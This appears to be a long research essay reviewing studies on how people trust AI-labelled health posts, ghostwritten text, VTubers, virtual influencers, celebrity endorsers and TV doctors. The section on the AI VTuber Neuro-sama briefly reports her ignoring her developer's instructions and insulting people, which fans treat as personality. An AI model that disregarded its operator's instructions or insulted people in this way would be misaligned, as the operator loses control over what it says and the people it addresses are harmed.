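Public health agencies don't usually name the writers of their social media posts. If an agency says that an AI wrote a post, readers learn only that the AI took the place of an anonymous employee. Any fall in trust is therefore unlikely to come from learning that a particular person didn't write the words.

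In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study presented in 2025, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health authority. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI. One group saw them labeled as AI-generated, a second saw them labeled as AI-edited, a third saw a denial that the agency had used AI, and a fourth saw no mention of AI. A fifth group read the posts without a label and was then told that, according to news reports, the agency had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

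The AI labels lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, where the average was above 6. Labeling a post "edited" by AI lowered its credibility at least as much as labeling it "generated". Denying the use of AI didn't make posts significantly more credible than saying nothing, so people probably weren't suspicious until someone raised the subject.

Finding out afterwards damaged trust in the agency much more. Participants who found out late rated it half a point less trustworthy than those who had known from the start. It is less clear whether early disclosure harmed the agency at all, because the paper's results section reports a small loss of trust after disclosure, while its discussion section reports none from early disclosure. The people who found out late also learned that the agency had hidden something, and they might have reacted the same way if it had hidden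 a human contractor.

People who saw an AI label also learned less from the posts, answering roughly three percentage points fewer questions correctly. This estimate combines the overall score of about 79% with the label's coefficient of −0.19 in a logistic model, which corresponds to 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. Long and colleagues seem to have misread their regression when they reported a loss of 17% of the information. The smaller loss still matters, since the posts were identical and the information in them was just as useful.

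Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied trust in people who admit using AI in their own work. Their 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, and University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives examples in which trust fell by 16% to 20%. Trust still fell when the admission was worded differently or disclosure was compulsory. As in the public health study, trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves.

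One of these experiments comes close to comparing an AI ghostwriter with a human one. According to Glessmer (2025), students trusted a teacher who admitted using AI to grade a test less than one who said a teaching assistant had graded it, or one who said nothing. The teacher who used AI and the teacher who used an assistant had both delegated the grading, so students apparently cared who or what did it.

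Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, collected 990 evaluations from 261 people, who judged writers before and after learning how much AI had helped with the writing. Disclosure generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially when the writing was a social or personal message. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and some appreciated it.

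### A label that hid the difference between true and false

In most of these experiments the text was good, so any loss of trust in it was undeserved. Labels might still be useful if they made people more careful with text that was wrong. China and the European Union now require labels on some AI-generated material, partly in the hope that readers will examine it more closely.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested this with 433 people in China. Each participant rated eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four true and four false, about food and health. GPT-4 had written all of them. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red label at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

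The label made true posts less believable and false posts more believable. The table, derived from the study's regression estimates, shows credibility on a five-point scale relative to a labeled true post.

| Kind of post | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.21 | 0 |
| False | −0.63 | +0.09 |

Without the label, readers rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated false posts slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The label took away most or all of their ability to tell the two apart. If trust is meant to follow reliability, this is much worse than a uniform fall in trust.

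Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associated AI with objectivity, which helped the false posts, but also with coldness, which hurt the true ones. A simpler possibility is that the AI label made readers less sure of their own judgment. That would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle, because the researchers had chosen true posts that people found credible in a pretest and false posts that people found doubtful.

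The false posts also gained far more on one of the two topics, the safety and washing of food, than on the other. The experiment included only four false posts, too few to conclude that AI labels generally help misinformation. Most earlier studies found that labels lowered people's opinion of a text, but many did not test true and false information separately.

### Broken expectations, missing effort or doubtful accuracy

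"Expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". Blog readers may predict that an executive will use a ghostwriter and still think that he ought to write his own posts. If ghostwriting reduces trust only because it surprises people, the loss should disappear once everyone knows about it. The blog survey suggests otherwise, and Schilke and Reimann found that people who already knew about the AI use still lost trust when the user disclosed it. So surprise can't be the whole explanation, although it may have been important for the nurses.

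Trust in personal messages may fall because readers think the sender made less effort. Participants in the study by Nakano and colleagues said that AI help made a message seem less sincere and its writer less hardworking. That complaint is reasonable for a condolence letter, which is valuable partly because someone took the time to write it, but less so for a post on strep throat.

In the grading experiment, a teacher who used a human assistant also avoided most of the work. If students cared only about the teacher's effort, admitting to using an assistant should have lowered trust about as much as admitting to using a machine. They may instead want a person to have read their answers, or they may think an assistant grades better than a machine.

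In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann tried to trace, step by step, why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Their experiment supported a chain in which disclosure makes a person's way of working seem less typical, which makes the person seem less committed, then less authentic, and finally less trustworthy. They left out competence because AI help can make someone look more or less capable. That choice was defensible, but it means we can't tell from the chain how much of the loss of trust came from doubts about the quality of the work.

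Doubts about accuracy seem to matter. Schilke and Reimann found that the trust penalty was smaller among people who believed that AI is accurate, but it did not disappear. The nurses, however, thought the ghostwritten paper was much less honest while barely changing their view of its accuracy. And in the Chinese experiment, the AI label hurt true posts more than false ones, which we would not expect if readers took it only as a warning that a text might be wrong.

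Trust may depend more on what people think the AI did than on whether it was used. Long and colleagues describe a study by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Most participants assumed that the AI had done everything. The label stopped lowering trust when the researchers explained that the AI had played only a limited role, such as making the text clearer or helping with a draft. The single word "edited" on a health post did not have this effect, perhaps because readers could learn so little from it about what a person had done.

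More detailed disclosures may not help either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted news, describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the news, though around two thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures.

Readers who are told that the AI played only a small part learn that a person did most of the work and probably checked the result. To separate the effects of drafting and checking, an experiment would have to vary who did each independently. If readers trusted a text that an AI drafted and an expert checked as much as one the expert wrote, then they had mainly been worried about mistakes. If they still trusted it less, they would seem to want a human author even when the text is right.

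## Do audiences care who is behind a computer-generated character?

Most people in the ghostwriting experiments had no particular reason to suspect a hidden writer until the researchers mentioned one. Viewers of a VTuber know from the start that a hidden person is voicing the cartoon character on screen. VTubers therefore let us ask whether audiences mind a hidden person when the hiding is part of the show, and whether they mind if that person is replaced.

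### The person inside

The performer usually sits at a computer with a camera pointed at her face. Software such as Live2D follows her expressions and moves the eyebrows, eyes and mouth of a drawing to match. She triggers other movements with computer commands. Performers with full-body motion capture, which is expensive, can move a whole 3D figure. On a typical stream the character sings, chats or plays a video game, and answers comments as viewers type them. The Japanese word for the performer is *nakanohito*, "the person inside".

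The performer behind a VTuber contributes much more than a voice. A new VTuber usually arrives with a video introducing a simple persona, such as a vampire or a princess. But the streams are long and mostly unscripted, so the performer's own personality tends to show through. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2021) interviewed devoted viewers in China for *More Kawaii than a Real-Person Live Streamer*. One viewer said that many new VTubers astonish everyone by not acting like their persona at all. Another felt closer to Kagura Mea, a VTuber known for swearing and asking for money, than to ordinary anime characters, because Mea talked about real events such as a recent typhoon in Japan.

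Performers who work alone usually own their characters, but those who work for an agency usually don't, and the agency can give the character to someone else. In January 2020, agencies ran 94 of the 100 most followed VTubers on YouTube, so nearly all the performers who had made those characters popular could have been replaced.

### Viewers who said a replacement would not matter

Lu and colleagues spoke to 21 people who had watched VTubers at least weekly for at least a year. Eighteen were male, most were students, and the oldest was 27. They all came from online communities of anime fans, so they may not resemble casual viewers.

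These viewers helped keep the performers hidden. Seventeen of them came from a forum whose first rule banned discussion of performers' identities. Most said they respected the performers' privacy, but some were also protecting their own enjoyment. One told the researchers about a fan who dug up a photograph of Kagura Mea's performer, found that she didn't look as he had imagined, and never watched her again. VTuber fans seem to deliberately avoid the kind of unwelcome discovery that made visitors cry in the Betty Crocker lobby.

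Most of the viewers the researchers asked said it wouldn't matter to them if an agency replaced their favourite VTuber's performer. Some thought a show's quality came from the whole team, so a professional team could maintain it with someone new. Others cared about the performer's skill and would keep watching if the new one was interesting enough. One compared a series of performers to the stages of a person's life.

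No interviewee would accept a new performer without first confirming that the company had treated the old one fairly. This condition implies that the person behind the character mattered to them, though they may not have needed her to stay.

Lu and colleagues describe two cases that fit this condition. In April 2019, four performers in the Game Club project accused its company of overwork and sexual harassment. The company soon replaced all four, viewers boycotted the project, and it closed. When a performer resigned from another project, ReVdol, for personal reasons, viewers mostly supported her. Both audiences lost performers they knew, but only Game Club's viewers had reason to think the company had wronged the performers. Two cases can't settle the matter, and Game Club lost its whole cast at once, which might have annoyed viewers even if everyone had left happily.

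There are also reasons to discount what the interviewees said about themselves. The question was hypothetical, and accepting the loss of a favourite performer is easier before it happens. The study only included people who watched every week, so it excluded anyone who had given up VTubers altogether after a replacement. Three months before the interviews began in November 2019, many Chinese fans had reacted much less calmly to a possible replacement.

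### The revolt over Kizuna AI

Kizuna AI appeared in 2016 and was the first VTuber. She was a cheerful, rather careless girl who claimed to be an advanced artificial intelligence, although a human performed her. In 2019 Activ8, the company behind her, began using several performers for the same character. *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt* (Morrissy, 2019) reported fans' reaction on bilibili, a Chinese video site.

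| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | A video introduces four Kizuna AIs, each with a different voice |
| 30 June | A fifth, who speaks Chinese, appears at a concert |
| 30 July | A commercial uses the third voice instead of the original |
| 6 August | Two new videos show the character with a facial expression from pornographic comics; her bilibili channel peaks at just under 1 million subscribers |
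| 8 August | The channel says that it records and schedules its videos in advance |
| Mid-August | The channel has just over 900,000 subscribers |

The original voice actor had been appearing less often since the others arrived, and fans suspected the company meant to phase her out. The company had announced no such plan, but it didn't directly address her future in its statement of 8 August.

The channel lost about a tenth of its subscribers in roughly a week. Fans may have left because they disliked having several performers, feared losing the original one, objected to the two videos, or resented how the company handled their complaints.

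The dates count against the first reason. The channel had its most subscribers on 6 August, more than ten weeks after the company showed four Kizuna AIs side by side. If fans couldn't tolerate several people sharing a character, we would expect the channel to have started losing subscribers in June. They may have needed time to notice that the original was disappearing, but in that case her disappearance bothered them rather than the sharing.

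The timing of the revolt fits the videos much better, and fans who commented on them complained of disrespect to the original character. But the videos came from the new project, and fans saw them as typical of its direction. If the original performer had made a similar mistake, she might only have had to apologize and face brief criticism. So the videos probably set off the revolt, while the fear of replacement explains why fans took them so seriously.

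The company's handling of the dispute may have led more people to unsubscribe. On bilibili's video about the dispute, other users could not see any comment that named Activ8, so people who wanted to protest had few options besides unsubscribing. Some may have left to send the company a message and would have come back if it had responded well. But some people who had lost interest probably never unsubscribed.

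Radio listeners in the 1920s accepted a different Betty Crocker in every city, but each listener normally heard only one. Kizuna AI's audience could compare her voices in a single video, and once they had picked a favourite, a promise that she was still the same character was unlikely to satisfy them.

*Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025) draws the stronger conclusion that Kizuna AI was terminated largely because of the extra performers, and that later research has shown the performer to be vital to a VTuber's identity, contrary to what many viewers interviewed in 2019 and 2020 said. Its only source for the claim about Kizuna AI is a fan's timeline from 2019, which is good evidence of what fans were angry about that summer but poor evidence of why a company ended the character. The two views may also conflict less than they seem to, because viewers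 who would accept a new performer after a friendly departure could still revolt if they suspected a company of quietly pushing the old one out.

### An AI in the performer's place

Kizuna AI was a person pretending to be an AI, but Neuro-sama, the VTuber studied by Wei and colleagues, has no performer. AI models generate her words, voice and movements. She began in 2018 as a program that played a rhythm game and returned in December 2022 as a talking character on Twitch, a live-streaming site, where she had 845,000 followers by September 2025. Her twin, Evil Neuro, began as a clone. Their developer, a British programmer known as Vedal, appears beside them as a small green turtle and sometimes works on their code during the show.

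The researchers collected about 108,000 Reddit posts and comments and 136,000 YouTube comments, written between January 2023 and May 2025. They used a language model to pick out those relevant to each research question, sorted these into topics with a second program, and read the 100 most representative posts on each topic. When they checked samples by hand, the language model's labels were right 96.4% of the time on average. That is reassuring for common subjects but less so for rare ones, because if only 2% of posts express an opinion, a program that never finds it will still be right 98% of the time.

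Fans treated Neuro-sama's mistakes as part of her personality. When she ignored Vedal's instructions, they called it teenage rebellion. When she repeated herself, some said she was an unloved child who wanted attention. After she got a simple sum wrong, they joked that "10 + 9 = 21" was how to tell the real Neuro from a fake. Among posts about her bad or odd behaviour, 22% on Reddit and 7% on YouTube were about this sort of blunder, and another 12% on Reddit and 27% on YouTube were about her randomness.

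Fans also laughed at Neuro-sama's insults. Viewers of human VTubers forgive a lot of rudeness because the avatar partly separates the performer from the words, but earlier research found that they still objected to some subjects, such as racism. Wei and colleagues suggest that fans excuse Neuro-sama more completely because her words don't represent anybody's views. In Goffman's terms, they hear an insult with no principal, and anyone who takes offence looks silly.

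The same fans excused the software for its words but still expected a person to answer for the consequences. Some hoped that Neuro-sama would never talk about Taiwan, a subject that had already ended one popular VTuber's career and driven her agency out of the Chinese market. They knew that Neuro-sama had no politics of her own, but they worried that Vedal might carelessly put something into her short-term memory before a stream and that the resulting scandal would damage the whole project.

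People posting about Vedal discussed his judgment, his wellbeing and his friendships with the human VTubers who appear on the show, and some said they would stop watching if someone else took over. Fans of human VTubers have similar worries about performers. Wei and colleagues conclude that these concerns have moved from the performer to the developer. This seems plausible, but the study had no matching set of comments about a human VTuber, so the comparison rests on earlier research. Even though the researchers looked specifically for concerns about the developer, under 4% of the posts related to them.

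Fans were also sceptical that AI would soon replace performers in general. Most of the people posting liked an AI performer, but about 12,000 posts suggested that AI could not replace performers soon, while about 5,000 suggested that it could. The sceptics' most common argument was that Vedal, the guest VTubers and the fans made the show worth watching. One wrote that Neuro-sama's output was mostly nonsense if you listened to it on its own.

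The fans deserved some of the credit, since many discussed character traits they had invented themselves. Evil Neuro appeared on stream less often than her sister, so fans decided that she was the unloved twin and that this was why she was evil. Fans also enjoyed the twins' references to jokes from earlier streams, which made the characters feel continuous even as their software changed.

These comments show a lot about how much viewers enjoy Neuro-sama but very little about whether they trust what she says. When she gets a sum wrong, nobody has relied on her for the answer, and a fan who laughs may know exactly how unreliable her arithmetic is. The same fan might believe her about a new game's release date, but the comments wouldn't show this unless he happened to mention it. Viewers who found her tiresome or offensive are also probably underrepresented, since most had no reason to join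 her forum. Only an experiment that varied how often she was right could show whether viewers trust her factual claims.

### Virtual influencers in experiments

Advertising experiments on virtual influencers provide more controlled evidence. A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with a social media following, usually run by a company. Lil Miquela, for example, had more than 2.7 million followers by 2021. Staff can prepare the character's pictures and captions in advance, so unlike a VTuber, it doesn't need a regular performer. In a typical experiment, researchers show some participants a human influencer recommending a product and others a virtual one, then compare the two groups' responses.

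*Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, June 2025), a conference paper, pooled 75 experiments with 27,711 participants. It found that virtual influencers were generally less persuasive than human ones, particularly in how people perceived them and felt about them. The journal version, *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, March 2026), covers 46 experiments and reaches a narrower conclusion. People had less favourable attitudes to virtual influencers and their messages, but the two kinds of influencer did equally well on how people perceived the message, what they intended to do and what they actually did.

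If this is right, people like virtual influencers less but are no less ready to act on their recommendations. What people say about a source would then, once again, be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. However, Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, pooled 135 experiments on engagement and purchase intention and found that human influencers were more effective than virtual ones. They also compared influencers with celebrities and brands' own posts, so only some of the experiments involved virtual characters. Still, the two analyses seem to disagree about intentions, so it is too early to say that the human advantage is limited to attitudes.

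Follower counts mattered in both versions of the first analysis. Virtual influencers did worse than humans when they had few followers or when the experiment didn't show the number. In the journal version, the gap was negligible when both had many followers. A large following may reassure people that a strange-looking account is established and that others take it seriously, but it is almost no evidence that the product it promotes works.

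*How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 64,545 participants, reports that follower size has no significant impact on purchase intention. This need not contradict the previous point, because the meta-analysis excluded experiments that compared virtual influencers with human ones. It tested whether follower size changed how strongly purchase intention correlated with other factors, such as credibility. The correlation with credibility was 0.69 for characters with large followings and 0.52 for those with small ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A virtual influencer could still become more credible by gaining followers, and so catch up with a human rival.

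The conference paper also pooled 29 experiments, with 6,497 participants, comparing human-like characters with anime-like ones. The human-like characters were generally more persuasive. In the journal version, they did better on how people perceived the source and what people intended to do, but not on other outcomes. More realism doesn't always help, because a figure that is almost human can seem eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley.

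These results seem to conflict with the success of VTubers, nearly all of whom look like anime characters. But appearance probably matters most to people who know little else about a character, just as a mascot's features mattered most to customers who barely knew the brand. Participants in an experiment typically spend a few minutes with a character, while a VTuber's fans may have spent hundreds of hours with her.

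### When the virtual character does better

In their Hungarian review *A virtuális nem olyan hiteles?* ("Is the virtual less credible?"), Kenyeres and Szűts (2025) sorted 73 studies by whether human or virtual influencers came out ahead. Thirty clearly favoured humans, 12 favoured humans with qualifications, 10 favoured virtual influencers and 21 found no clear difference. The 58% that favoured humans, with or without qualifications, are a majority, but not the "vast majority" described in the review's English summary.

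A count like this gives a study of 50 people the same weight as one of 5,000. The review also treated an influencer's ability to make people want to buy as proof of credibility, so some of the 73 studies measured sales appeal rather than belief. One of the ten that favoured virtual influencers relied on interviews with marketing experts rather than members of the audience.

Several studies found an exception for practical products, which people judge by facts and specifications. Virtual influencers did better than humans with these products, while humans did better with products people buy for pleasure. Other studies found the reverse or close to it, so this pattern is uncertain. Virtual influencers also did better in studies where they promoted environmentally friendly behaviour or responded to a company's service failures.

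People who believe machines are objective may prefer virtual influencers for that reason. Boccacino (2025), in *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?*, describes research by T. Makana Chock and her students at Syracuse University, who found that people who held this belief strongly rated virtual influencers as more influential than human ones. But the belief fits poorly when a company's marketing staff write the character's captions, since writing for a virtual character doesn't make them impartial.

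Audiences seem more discerning about what a source could plausibly know. According to Kenyeres and Szűts, the human advantage shrank when the product did not have to be smelled or tasted. One study behind this point, *Making Sense?* (Zhou, Yan and Jiang, 2023), examined how consumers respond when virtual influencers describe sensory experiences. Consumers can reasonably doubt a soup recommendation from a character that can't eat, but this doubt is about the character, and the copywriter who wrote the recommendation may have tasted the soup.

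The experiments change whether the face belongs to a real person, but they usually don't change who wrote the words, or whether anyone did. A virtual influencer may be passing on an employee's honest opinion while a human one reads a company's script. So when people trust the virtual influencer less, we can't tell whether they think nobody is behind the character, dislike not knowing who is, or find a computer-generated face unappealing.

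In the studies in the Hungarian review that asked about responsibility, participants held virtual influencers less responsible than humans for an advertisement's results, whether good or bad. This may help a virtual character apologizing for a service failure, but it is less welcome to customers, who presumably want the company to take the blame.

### A person inside, or a keeper beside

Neuro-sama's popularity shows that a character can attract devoted fans without a human performer. But her creator appears alongside her, and her fans worry about him much as other fans worry about performers, so her popularity doesn't show that they would be content with no human at all.

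It isn't clear which part of Vedal's role matters to fans. He maintains the software, plays the exasperated father, makes friends with the guests and takes the blame when things go wrong. Wei and colleagues doubt that a professional team could take over, partly because the father-and-daughter act would disappear and partly because guests might treat a company's AI as an outsider. A fan who would quit if Vedal left might therefore care more about the double act than about having someone responsible for the AI.

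An experiment could separate these possibilities by introducing viewers to a new AI character and the person who runs it, then making only one change for each of three groups. The first group would see the character get a new voice and personality, the second would see an equally visible person take over, and the third would see a company name replace the person. If audiences want continuity, the first group should be the most upset. If they want somebody to be in charge, the third group should be. If they are attached to a particular person, the second group should be nearly as upset as the third.

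No one has run such an experiment yet, but the VTuber cases suggest that audiences care more about a character's continuity, and about someone being responsible for it, than about the person performing it. Kizuna AI's channel kept its audience for ten weeks with several performers, and began to lose it when the company seemed to be discarding the original performer and would not say what it planned. The viewers interviewed did not ask who the performer was or insist that she stay, but they expected the company to account for how it had treated her. Research on advertising gives more support to the view that a real human matters, at least to how much people like a source. Researchers have not shown in either setting that audiences check whether what the character says is right.

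## Does trust in a familiar persona follow how reliable it is?

The experiment in which four-year-olds heard Dora or Nemo get easy facts wrong was an unusually direct test of whether trust follows reliability, because it varied how accurate a familiar character was. Persuasion experiments on adults mostly keep the message the same and change who it is attributed to, so they measure how much a source's good reputation adds to persuasion, but not whether the source deserved that reputation.

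### The same article under two names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had Yale history students rate the trustworthiness of a long list of sources, in what the students took to be a general opinion survey. Five days later, they gave the students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, each with its source named at the end. Each article came in two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from essentially the same facts. Either version could be attributed to a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted.

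The table shows the share of students who moved towards an article's conclusion after reading it, minus the share who moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | New England Journal of Biology and Medicine | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Whether an atomic submarine was feasible | Robert Oppenheimer | 36.0% | Pravda | 0.0% |
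| Blame for the steel shortage | Bulletin of the National Resources Planning Board | 22.9% | An anti-labour newspaper columnist | −3.8% |
| The future of cinemas | Fortune | 12.9% | A film gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All topics | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so each overall percentage comes from 122 readings. On average, the percentage was about 16 points higher for a trusted name. The gossip columnist seems to have done better than Fortune on cinemas, but the difference is between five students out of 30 and four out of 31.

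Students were sensible to discount Pravda on submarines, since they couldn't check the engineering and a source's reputation is some evidence of its reliability. But Hovland and Weiss made up some of the sources in their experiment, so those sources had no track record. The medical journal was apparently one of them, with a name similar to that of the real New England Journal of Medicine. Nearly 95% of the students who rated it called it trustworthy. They may have confused it with the real journal, or a scholarly title may have been enough for them.

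A trusted name also made either conclusion more persuasive. Oppenheimer told some students that the submarine was feasible and others that it wasn't, and only one of these could be true. Trusting him therefore moved some students closer to the truth and others further from it.

The name of the source made little difference to what students learned. Just after reading, they answered 84% of the factual questions correctly when the source was trusted and 81.5% when it was not. Hovland and Weiss described the reader's attitude to a distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". This attitude was somewhat unstable because readers remembered both the facts and the reason for doubting them.

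### When the message outlasts its source

After four weeks the trusted names had lost their advantage. The net change in opinion had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for distrusted ones. This delayed rise is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and two colleagues first noticed it in American soldiers who watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The viewers differed more from other soldiers in their opinions nine weeks after the film than five days after it.

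Some of the students forgot who had told them, which may be part of the explanation, but 55% of those who had disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers need not forget the source entirely, as long as they no longer think of it when they think of the topic.

Later researchers argued for decades over whether the sleeper effect was real. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets in which people received a message and a reason to doubt it, such as a poor source or a disclaimer. It measured how opinions changed between a first test and a later one, which came on average about two and a half weeks after the message. The figures are in standard deviations, and a change of 0.2 is usually considered small.

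| What people received | Change in agreement over time |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to accept it | −0.21 |
| A message alone | −0.11 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Agreement with doubtful messages rose slightly, but it rose just as much among people who had read nothing. So on average, people did not come to agree with a message they had doubted. The gap in agreement between trusted and distrusted messages narrowed mainly because agreement with the trusted ones fell.

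A real rise, of 0.25, did appear, but only when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned the reason for doubt after reading it. One explanation is that the message and the warning have opposite effects, and the warning's effect fades faster because it came second.

Disclaimers produced a rise of 0.22, and poor sources a rise of only 0.02. The disclaimers always came last, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but even when people learned of the poor source at the end, the rise was just 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. So the sleeper effect is weakest when the reason for doubt is who is speaking, which is the case that would matter most for personas.

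Personas also repeat their names. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín include, agreement with a doubtful source rose by 0.11 if nobody mentioned the source again, and fell by 0.21 if the experimenters reminded people of it just before the second test. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but both directions make sense. If someone has lost faith in Betty Crocker, the signature on the next letter can remind her of her doubts. She is more likely to be persuaded when a neighbour passes on the recipe without saying where it came from.

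People's first reactions are perhaps more worrying than their later ones. In 26 of the data sets, people who had a reason to doubt a message could be compared with people who had never read it. Immediately after reading the message, the doubters agreed with it more than the people who hadn't read it, by 0.19. This suggests that a bad reputation reduces a persona's influence without removing it. That isn't always a mistake, because an unreliable source can make a good argument.

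### What a celebrity adds

Experiments on celebrity endorsement have much the same design, with a product in place of the article. Some participants see the product with a famous person, and others see it with an ordinary person, another kind of endorsement or none. Across 46 such studies, with 10,357 participants, celebrities had an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

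The effect of a celebrity endorsement depends on the outcome measured and the comparison used. Celebrities improved attitudes to the product by 0.24 compared with no endorsement. On average, they had no effect on people's intentions, such as to buy the product or volunteer for a cause. The studies measured behaviour only through these stated intentions, usually just after participants had seen the advertisement, so they provide little evidence of what people later bought.

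Consumers preferred a quality seal or an award to a celebrity by 0.44. This is encouraging, because a seal usually means someone has tested the product. Both celebrities and invented brand characters influenced opinions of unfamiliar products more than opinions of familiar ones.

Celebrities were more persuasive when they merely appeared with a product than when they openly recommended it, which is harder to reconcile with good judgment by viewers. The largest predicted effect on attitudes, 0.90, was for a male actor who suited an unfamiliar product and said nothing about it. In Goffman's terms, a celebrity who recommends a watch is at least partly a principal, because he is committed to a claim that may turn out to be false. One who simply wears the watch has claimed nothing, yet he is more persuasive. Viewers probably resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them, which doesn't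 protect them from subtler attempts.

### Influencers and the trouble with self-report

Human influencers look more persuasive than celebrities in the research, partly because researchers often measure the two differently. *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) pooled 58 studies with 25,080 participants. Most of the studies were surveys that asked people how credible they found an influencer and how they felt about the influencer, the content or the brand.

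| Outcome | Kind of outcome | Correlation with perceived credibility | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the influencer | Attitude | 0.73 | 4 |
| View of the brand | Attitude | 0.67 | 3 |
| View of the content | Attitude | 0.60 | 4 |
| Purchase intention | Intention | 0.47 | 9 |
| Engagement | Behaviour, often self-reported | 0.67 | 3 |

The first correlation is so high that the two questions may be measuring nearly the same thing. Someone who likes a fitness influencer will tend to rate them favourably on every trait, whether honesty or pleasantness. Purchase intention, which commits people to slightly more, had the weakest link to credibility.

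Some results also depend on the method. The correlation between an influencer's perceived expertise and engagement was 0.36 in surveys but 0.03 in experiments, though three experiments are too few to conclude that expertise doesn't matter. The correlation between trustworthiness and purchase intention was higher in experiments (0.52) than in surveys (0.40), so we can't attribute most of the survey correlations to people's overall liking for the influencer.

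Across a larger body of research covering 251 papers, credibility correlated with attitudes, engagement, purchase intention and purchase behaviour at between 0.49 and 0.55. The only result for sales was a correlation of 0.09. One result can't overturn the others, but it is striking that research on a commercial question has so rarely measured sales.

Moji Barari and colleagues pooled experiments and found that influencers do affect both engagement and purchase outcomes. But these outcomes don't measure how reliable the influencers are. A skincare influencer's followers could rate her as an expert, buy the cream she recommends and go on rating her as an expert, even if the cream does nothing. Every correlation in the table would be high for such a group. To find out whether their trust was calibrated, a researcher would also have to test the cream.

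### Bonds and sponsorship labels

*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) combined 120 studies from four decades and found that parasocial relationships also correlate strongly with persuasion. These relationships were stronger with figures people saw as similar to themselves, much as friendships are.

They found no significant link between parasocial relationships and a lack of ordinary social ties. This supports Horton and Wohl's view of devoted viewers, and it means we can't explain away a persona's influence by assuming that only isolated people are susceptible.

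A correlation between bonds and persuasion could arise in at least two ways. A bond may make people less critical of what a persona says, or people may bond with personas whose advice has served them well, in which case the bond partly reflects reliability. The woman whose cakes kept rising would have had good reason to grow fonder of the letters. But a bond formed over good recipes might also make her less critical of bad advice on other subjects.

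Studies of sponsorship labels show how people respond to a specific reason for caution. When an influencer discloses that a company paid for a post, followers learn that she has a motive to exaggerate. People who saw a disclosure were more likely to recognise an attempt to persuade (a correlation of 0.36 across 33 results). But disclosure's correlations with attitudes (−0.01) and purchase intention (0.06) were not distinguishable from zero.

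So people notice the advertisement but, on average, want the product as much as before. They may have already assumed that the influencer was being paid. Some may also respect her for admitting it, which would offset others being put off by the payment. A follower can reasonably believe that she is paid and still telling the truth, particularly if her earlier recommendations were good.

A strong bond with an influencer might weaken the effect of a label because followers don't notice it, or because they notice it and don't care. There is faint support for the first explanation. Followers who identified more with an influencer were slightly less likely to recognise a persuasion attempt, with a correlation of −0.15 that was only borderline significant. But people who identify closely with an influencer may also be younger or less familiar with advertising, which could explain the correlation.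 A better test would show the same post, with and without a label, to both long-standing followers and strangers. If the label made only the strangers more cautious, the bond would be the likely reason.

### Advice from television doctors

To judge whether trust in a persona is deserved, we need to know how often the persona is right. Medical talk shows are useful because their hosts give a lot of specific advice that researchers can compare with published evidence. Korownyk and colleagues did this in *Televised medical talk shows* (BMJ, 2014). They watched 40 episodes each of two popular American programmes, The Dr. Oz Show and The Doctors, and picked 80 recommendations at random from each show. Experienced reviewers then searched for evidence on each recommendation.

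| What the evidence did | The Dr. Oz Show | The Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the recommendation | 46% | 63% |
| Contradicted it | 15% | 14% |
| None found | 39% | 24% |

The standard for support was low, since a single case study counted. Evidence that the reviewers found at least somewhat believable supported only 33% of the recommendations on The Dr. Oz Show and 53% of those on The Doctors. A lack of evidence doesn't make advice wrong, and some of the unsupported advice was surely harmless common sense. But the hosts gave viewers little help in telling good advice from bad, and they mentioned a possible conflict of interest for fewer than one recommendation in a hundred.

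The study measured the programmes' reliability, not their viewers' trust. The Dr. Oz Show had the larger audience, about 2.9 million viewers a day against roughly 2.3 million for the other programme, even though the evidence supported less of its advice. But people watch television for company or amusement, and someone who enjoys a programme every afternoon may never have changed her diet because of it, so the larger audience doesn't prove that trust is unrelated to reliability. Two programmes are also too few to establish a relationship between popularity and accuracy.

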